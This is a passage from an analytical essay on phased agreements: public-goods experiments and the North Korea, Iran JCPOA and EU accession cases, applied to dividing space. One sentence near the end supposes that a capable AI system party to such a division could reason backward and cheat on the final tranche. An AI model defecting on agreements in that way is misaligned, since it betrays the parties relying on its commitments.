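*Giving Little by Little* (Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund, 2007) is a laboratory test of Schelling's example of two donors to the Red Cross. Each member of a three-person group received six chips worth 10 cents each. A chip put into the group account paid 5 cents to every member, up to a target of 12 chips. Some groups had one chance to give and others had four. In half the sessions, reaching the target also brought each member a 10-cent bonus. The 240 participants played 15 games each and earned about $15 on average.

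With payoffs like these, a selfish player gives nothing in a single round. Marx and Matthews's theory of completion bonuses predicts that four rounds can help, but only if they end with a bonus.

| Condition | Average group contribution, out of 18 chips |
|---|---|
| One round, no bonus | 2.7 |
| One round, with bonus | 3.0 |
| Four rounds, no bonus | 5.2 |
| Four rounds, with bonus | 6.5 |
| Four rounds, no bonus, no news of others' gifts | 4.2 |

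Having four rounds roughly doubled contributions, with or without the bonus. The bonus raised the number of groups that reached the target from 18 of 300 to 38 of 300. Still, about seven in eight groups failed even when completing the project was an equilibrium.

The last row counts against Schelling's explanation. If small steps work because each donor can test the others while risking little, they should stop working when donors can't see what the others gave. Duffy and colleagues recruited another 60 people to check, and contributions stayed well above the one-round level. The difference between groups that could see what others gave and groups that couldn't was not statistically significant. Donors who had this information did respond to it. In the four-round games without a bonus, they gave something 34% of the time after others had given and 9% of the time after others had not. But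 that response does not explain most of the overall increase.

One plausible explanation is that four rounds offer four chances to give by mistake. Since nobody can give less than zero, mistakes push the total up. Duffy and colleagues also suggest that six chips may have been too few to let people signal with small gifts. The experiment was meant to test both trust and the incentive from a bonus, but it doesn't strongly support either. The only penalty for a free rider was that the others could respond by giving less.

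### When players cannot take a move back

Lockwood and Thomas's model predicts that irreversibility slows cooperation. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2023) found this effect in *Irreversibility and Monitoring in Dynamic Games*, where irreversibility lowered contributions in the early periods of a repeated public goods game. It also made any gap between the two players' first contributions last longer. A party that concedes more at the start of a staged division might likewise stay at a disadvantage.

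In *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem*, Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016) report what looks like the opposite result. Their players accumulate more of a lasting public good when contributions are irreversible. The two findings may be compatible, because players in the reversible version can take from the common stock, so irreversibility protects what everyone has built. Both experiments concern incentives, and neither has a separate holder who decides whether a violator gets its next share. For space, it matters whether a party is prevented from withdrawing its own concession, which slows cooperation, or from raiding the remainder, which makes cooperation safer.

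*More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not* finds that making commitments that can only go up is not enough by itself to promote cooperation.

Lee and colleagues also find that imperfect monitoring persistently reduces contributions, because players can't match their conduct to what the others have done. But *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) finds that people sustain cooperation under imperfect monitoring by using more complex and more lenient strategies. This fits the earlier case for mild penalties when the evidence is doubtful.

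In *Monitoring institutions in indefinitely repeated games* (Camera and Casari, 2018), participants could pay to learn about a counterpart's past conduct or to create a public record of it. They used both options but cooperated no more than groups without them. Information about who cheated is of little use to people who have not agreed how to respond.

The speed of response seems to matter more. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, players could change their action at any moment during a 60-second prisoner's dilemma, and in most cases the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90%. The rate was less than half that with only eight decision points, and it approached zero in one-shot games. The incentive to cooperate comes from the threat of an immediate response, which only parties close to each other could make.

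### North Korea and the Agreed Framework

States have long used similar methods. Ye and colleagues note that agreements on trade, arms reduction and the environment have often been gradual, and cite *Engineering Cooperation* (Langlois and Langlois, 2001), which analyses phased international agreements with game theory. Treating such an agreement as a game means applying the compliance condition to both sides at every phase. In the three cases below, unlike in the experiments, someone held back something valuable.

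The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. North Korea was to freeze its plutonium-producing reactors and related plants within a month, monitored by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, it would get up to 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year. It would also get two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for making bombs, with a target date of 2003. The United States also promised to relax trade restrictions and move towards normal diplomatic relations.

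The agreement made each side's later steps depend on the other's. North Korea had to let the IAEA determine how much plutonium it had already made, but only once a "significant portion" of the reactor project was complete. The key nuclear components would arrive after that, and North Korea would finish dismantling its old reactors when the new ones were finished. The United States and KEDO, a consortium it had set up with South Korea and Japan to build the reactors, could therefore hold back the rest of the project, while North Korea could hold back inspections and dismantlement.

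The plutonium freeze held for eight years. In October 2002, American officials confronted North Korea over a secret programme to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb. KEDO stopped its oil shipments the next month. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a nuclear device in 2006.

The Framework did not make entirely clear what counted as a violation. Its freeze covered only named plutonium facilities, but it also committed North Korea to implementing a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment plants. The parties had not agreed on a procedure for judging a disputed breach or a scale of penalties, so the holders went straight from suspicion to cutting off the oil.

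The collapse has several possible explanations. One is that North Korea never meant to give up the bomb and used the deal to get oil while it worked on another way to build one. Another is that it hedged because the United States was not delivering. Fuel shipments often ran late, sanctions relief was slow, and KEDO poured the first concrete for the reactors only in August 2002, a year before the original target for completing them. A third is that the Bush administration was far more hostile to the deal than Clinton's had been.

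The evidence on North Korea's uranium enrichment has also changed. In 2007 an American intelligence official told the Senate that he had only medium confidence that the programme still existed. Three years later, North Korea showed the physicist Siegfried Hecker a plant with about 2,000 centrifuges, though this does not establish how far the work had gone by 2002.

The remainder was large enough, because almost the whole value of two reactors was still outstanding, but North Korea had reason to doubt that the reactors would ever arrive. A hidden programme also had a decent chance of escaping detection. North Korea had kept its spent fuel and its existing reactor, so when the oil stopped, it could resume making plutonium within months. The penalty therefore reduced what it had to lose by pursuing a bomb and left it able to build one.

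### Iran and the deal whose holder walked away

In the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme. The plan's text and UN Security Council Resolution 2231 set out the stages of the deal.

| Date | What Iran was to do | What the others were to release |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | Remove two-thirds of its centrifuges, ship out most of its enriched uranium and disable the core of the Arak reactor | Relief from most nuclear-related sanctions and access to frozen assets |
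| October 2023 | Seek ratification of a stricter inspection agreement | Further sanctions relief, including the end of some missile restrictions |
| October 2025 | Continue under limits that expired at various later dates | The end of the Security Council's special measures |

The sanctioning states could grant most of the relief at the first stage and still keep leverage, because sanctions relief is a flow of trade that they could shut off again. Under a procedure called snapback, a participant that alleged serious non-performance could take its complaint to the Security Council after a little over a month of consultations. The old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. This reversed the usual effect of the veto, so Iran's friends could not block the penalty and a single accuser could impose it.

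Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the main limits, apart from two small overruns in its stock of heavy water. The United States, the largest holder, was nevertheless the first party to abandon the deal. President Trump withdrew from it in May 2018 and restored American sanctions.

Iran stayed within the limits for about another year while the Europeans tried to preserve some of its trade. From 2019 it exceeded the limits in announced steps, first on the size of its uranium stock, then on enrichment levels and centrifuges. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. That August, Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback, and UN sanctions returned in September, though Russia and China called the move invalid.

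Trump said he left the deal because its limits would expire and because it didn't cover missiles or Iran's support for armed groups. Critics of the withdrawal put more weight on domestic politics. The deal was a political commitment, not a treaty ratified by the Senate, so a new president could leave with a signature. Iran complained that foreign banks had stayed away because they feared the remaining American sanctions, which made the relief worth less than Iran had expected. These explanations are compatible, and we can't tell from one case how much each mattered.

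Iran's compliance up to 2018 has rival explanations too. Iran may have feared losing the trade or being attacked, or it may have been content to wait for the limits to expire. Its gradual response after 2018 looks like the measured retaliation that theorists recommend, but a country that had wanted a bomb all along might have done much the same, because each step also moved Iran closer to one.

The power to trigger snapback was due to lapse in October 2025, and this deadline shaped the agreement's final months. The Europeans used the power seven weeks before it expired. A party that is about to lose the ability to carry out a threat may act on it while it still can.

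### What the European Union can withhold after entry

The European Union has admitted new members in stages for decades. The conditions agreed at Copenhagen in 1993 require stable democratic institutions, a working market economy and the ability to apply EU law. A candidate gets some trade access and aid early, then opens and closes negotiations on some 30 policy areas. Full membership, with a vote and much larger subsidies, comes last. Existing members control these benefits, and each can veto any important step. Candidates that fall short of the conditions usually face delays but are seldom expelled from the process.

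Ten countries joined the EU in 2004, Bulgaria and Romania in 2007 and Croatia in 2013. In *Governance by Conditionality* (2004), the political scientists Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier attribute the spread of EU rules in central and eastern Europe mainly to a believable promise of membership, where complying was not too difficult domestically. The main rival explanation is that many of these countries wanted to become market democracies anyway. Their reformers used the EU's demands to win arguments at home, and might have won some of those arguments without them.

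The promise of EU membership has to stay believable. North Macedonia changed its name to end a dispute with Greece, but France blocked the opening of its membership talks in 2019, and Bulgaria did so in 2020 over history and language. A unanimity rule encourages this kind of hold-up. Turkey began talks in 2005, but they have been stalled for years. Disputes over Cyprus, doubts in several member states about ever admitting Turkey, and Turkey's own turn away from democracy all contributed, and it is hard to say which came first.

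New EU members generally did not start cheating soon after entry, even though entry was the last large reward for compliance. Sedelmeier's *After Conditionality* (2008) found that, over the first four years, virtually all of the states that joined in 2004 had better records of complying with EU law than virtually all of the older members. Levitz and Pop-Eleches, in *Why No Backsliding?* (2010), found that reform slowed after accession but did not reverse. They attribute the lack of reversal to continued dependence on EU money and markets, and to closer contact between people in old and new member states.

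*Gradualism in Free Trade Agreements* (Chisik, 1998) gives a theoretical reason why leverage could even grow. As firms specialise and invest in serving a particular partner, leaving the agreement becomes more expensive, so the two countries can sustain lower tariffs than they could at first. A car factory built to supply Germany, for example, would lose value if trade with Germany broke down. Settlements in space would instead reduce leverage if they made their owners self-sufficient.

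The later record is worse. The governments of Hungary and Poland weakened the independence of their courts years after the countries joined the EU. Article 7 of the EU treaty allows the other members to suspend a member's voting rights, but only after all of them agree that there is a serious and persistent breach. Hungary and Poland each promised to protect the other. The EU opened proceedings against both but had not suspended either country's voting rights by the end of 2025.

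Withholding money worked somewhat better. A regulation adopted in 2020 lets a qualified majority of governments suspend funds when breaches of the rule of law threaten the EU's budget. In December 2022 they suspended about €6.3 billion meant for Hungary, and the European Commission held back much more under other rules. Hungary passed some judicial reforms, and a year later the Commission unblocked about €10 billion, on the eve of a summit where Hungary could have vetoed membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission said the reforms justified the release, while critics in the European Parliament saw it as payment for Hungary's cooperation. Poland began receiving its funds after voters replaced its government in 2023, though they may have done so for other reasons.

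Bulgaria and Romania joined the EU with reforms unfinished, so the European Commission kept monitoring their courts for 16 years. Other members also kept them out of the passport-free Schengen area, which they joined fully only in 2025. The EU's leverage over countries that have joined has thus come from benefits it had not yet granted or money it pays out each year, while a member's seat in EU decision-making, once granted, has mostly protected the member.

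### How far this evidence carries over

In all three cases, the party withholding a benefit owned or controlled it. North Korea could not seize an unbuilt reactor from KEDO, and Iran could not give itself access to American banks. A violator in space might take the resources held back, so these cases are evidence only of how a party responds to losing a benefit it cannot seize.

Outside powers were present in all three cases. The United States had an army in South Korea throughout the Agreed Framework, Iran faced both the Security Council and the threat of air strikes, and EU members are subject to a common court and trade under a common law. Any of these could explain compliance that seems to result from a phased schedule. They did not guarantee compliance, though, since two of the three agreements collapsed despite them.

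Laboratory experiments exclude outside powers, but their stakes are small. Andreoni and Samuelson found no significant difference in behaviour between students paid two cents a point and students paid six, though this comparison covers only small sums. Within their games, however, second-stage cooperation fell from 38% to 8% as that stage's share of the money rose from a tenth to nine-tenths. People seem more willing to cooperate when it costs them little, which is one more reason to discount a good record at low stakes.

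Students may also be poor stand-ins for the parties to a division of space. Duffy and colleagues note that there is little evidence that people can reason backward over more than one or two rounds. A government with a planning staff, or a capable AI system, could reason back from the last tranche more easily, and so might cheat when a student would not.

Three cases are too few to estimate a failure rate. Even if they were a random sample and the EU counted as a success, two failures in three would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%.

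The agreements states sign are not a random sample either. States often sign agreements that ask for little more than they would have done anyway, so a good compliance record may reflect easy promises. Fearon describes another selection effect in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*. When states care a lot about the future, an agreement is easier to enforce, but they also have more reason to hold out for better terms, because they will live with those terms for longer. As a result, they may never sign some of the agreements that their concern for the future would have made enforceable. This would be a serious problem in dividing galaxies, because the owners would have to live with their shares for billions of years.

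Selection can also make phasing look worse than it is, because enemies are more likely than friends to insist on proceeding step by step, and their agreements are more likely to fail anyway. The Agreed Framework failed, but to judge whether phasing made things worse, we would need to know what North Korea would have done under a single exchange or no deal, which nobody observed.

An experiment closer to the problem would be cheap to run. Players would receive a shared sum in instalments and could grab a multiple of each instalment. The others would vote on whether to release the next one, and in some sessions a violator could fight for the rest. Random assignment would remove the selection problem. Varying the size of the grab and the chance of winning the fight would show when people stop complying, though only for prizes of a few dollars.
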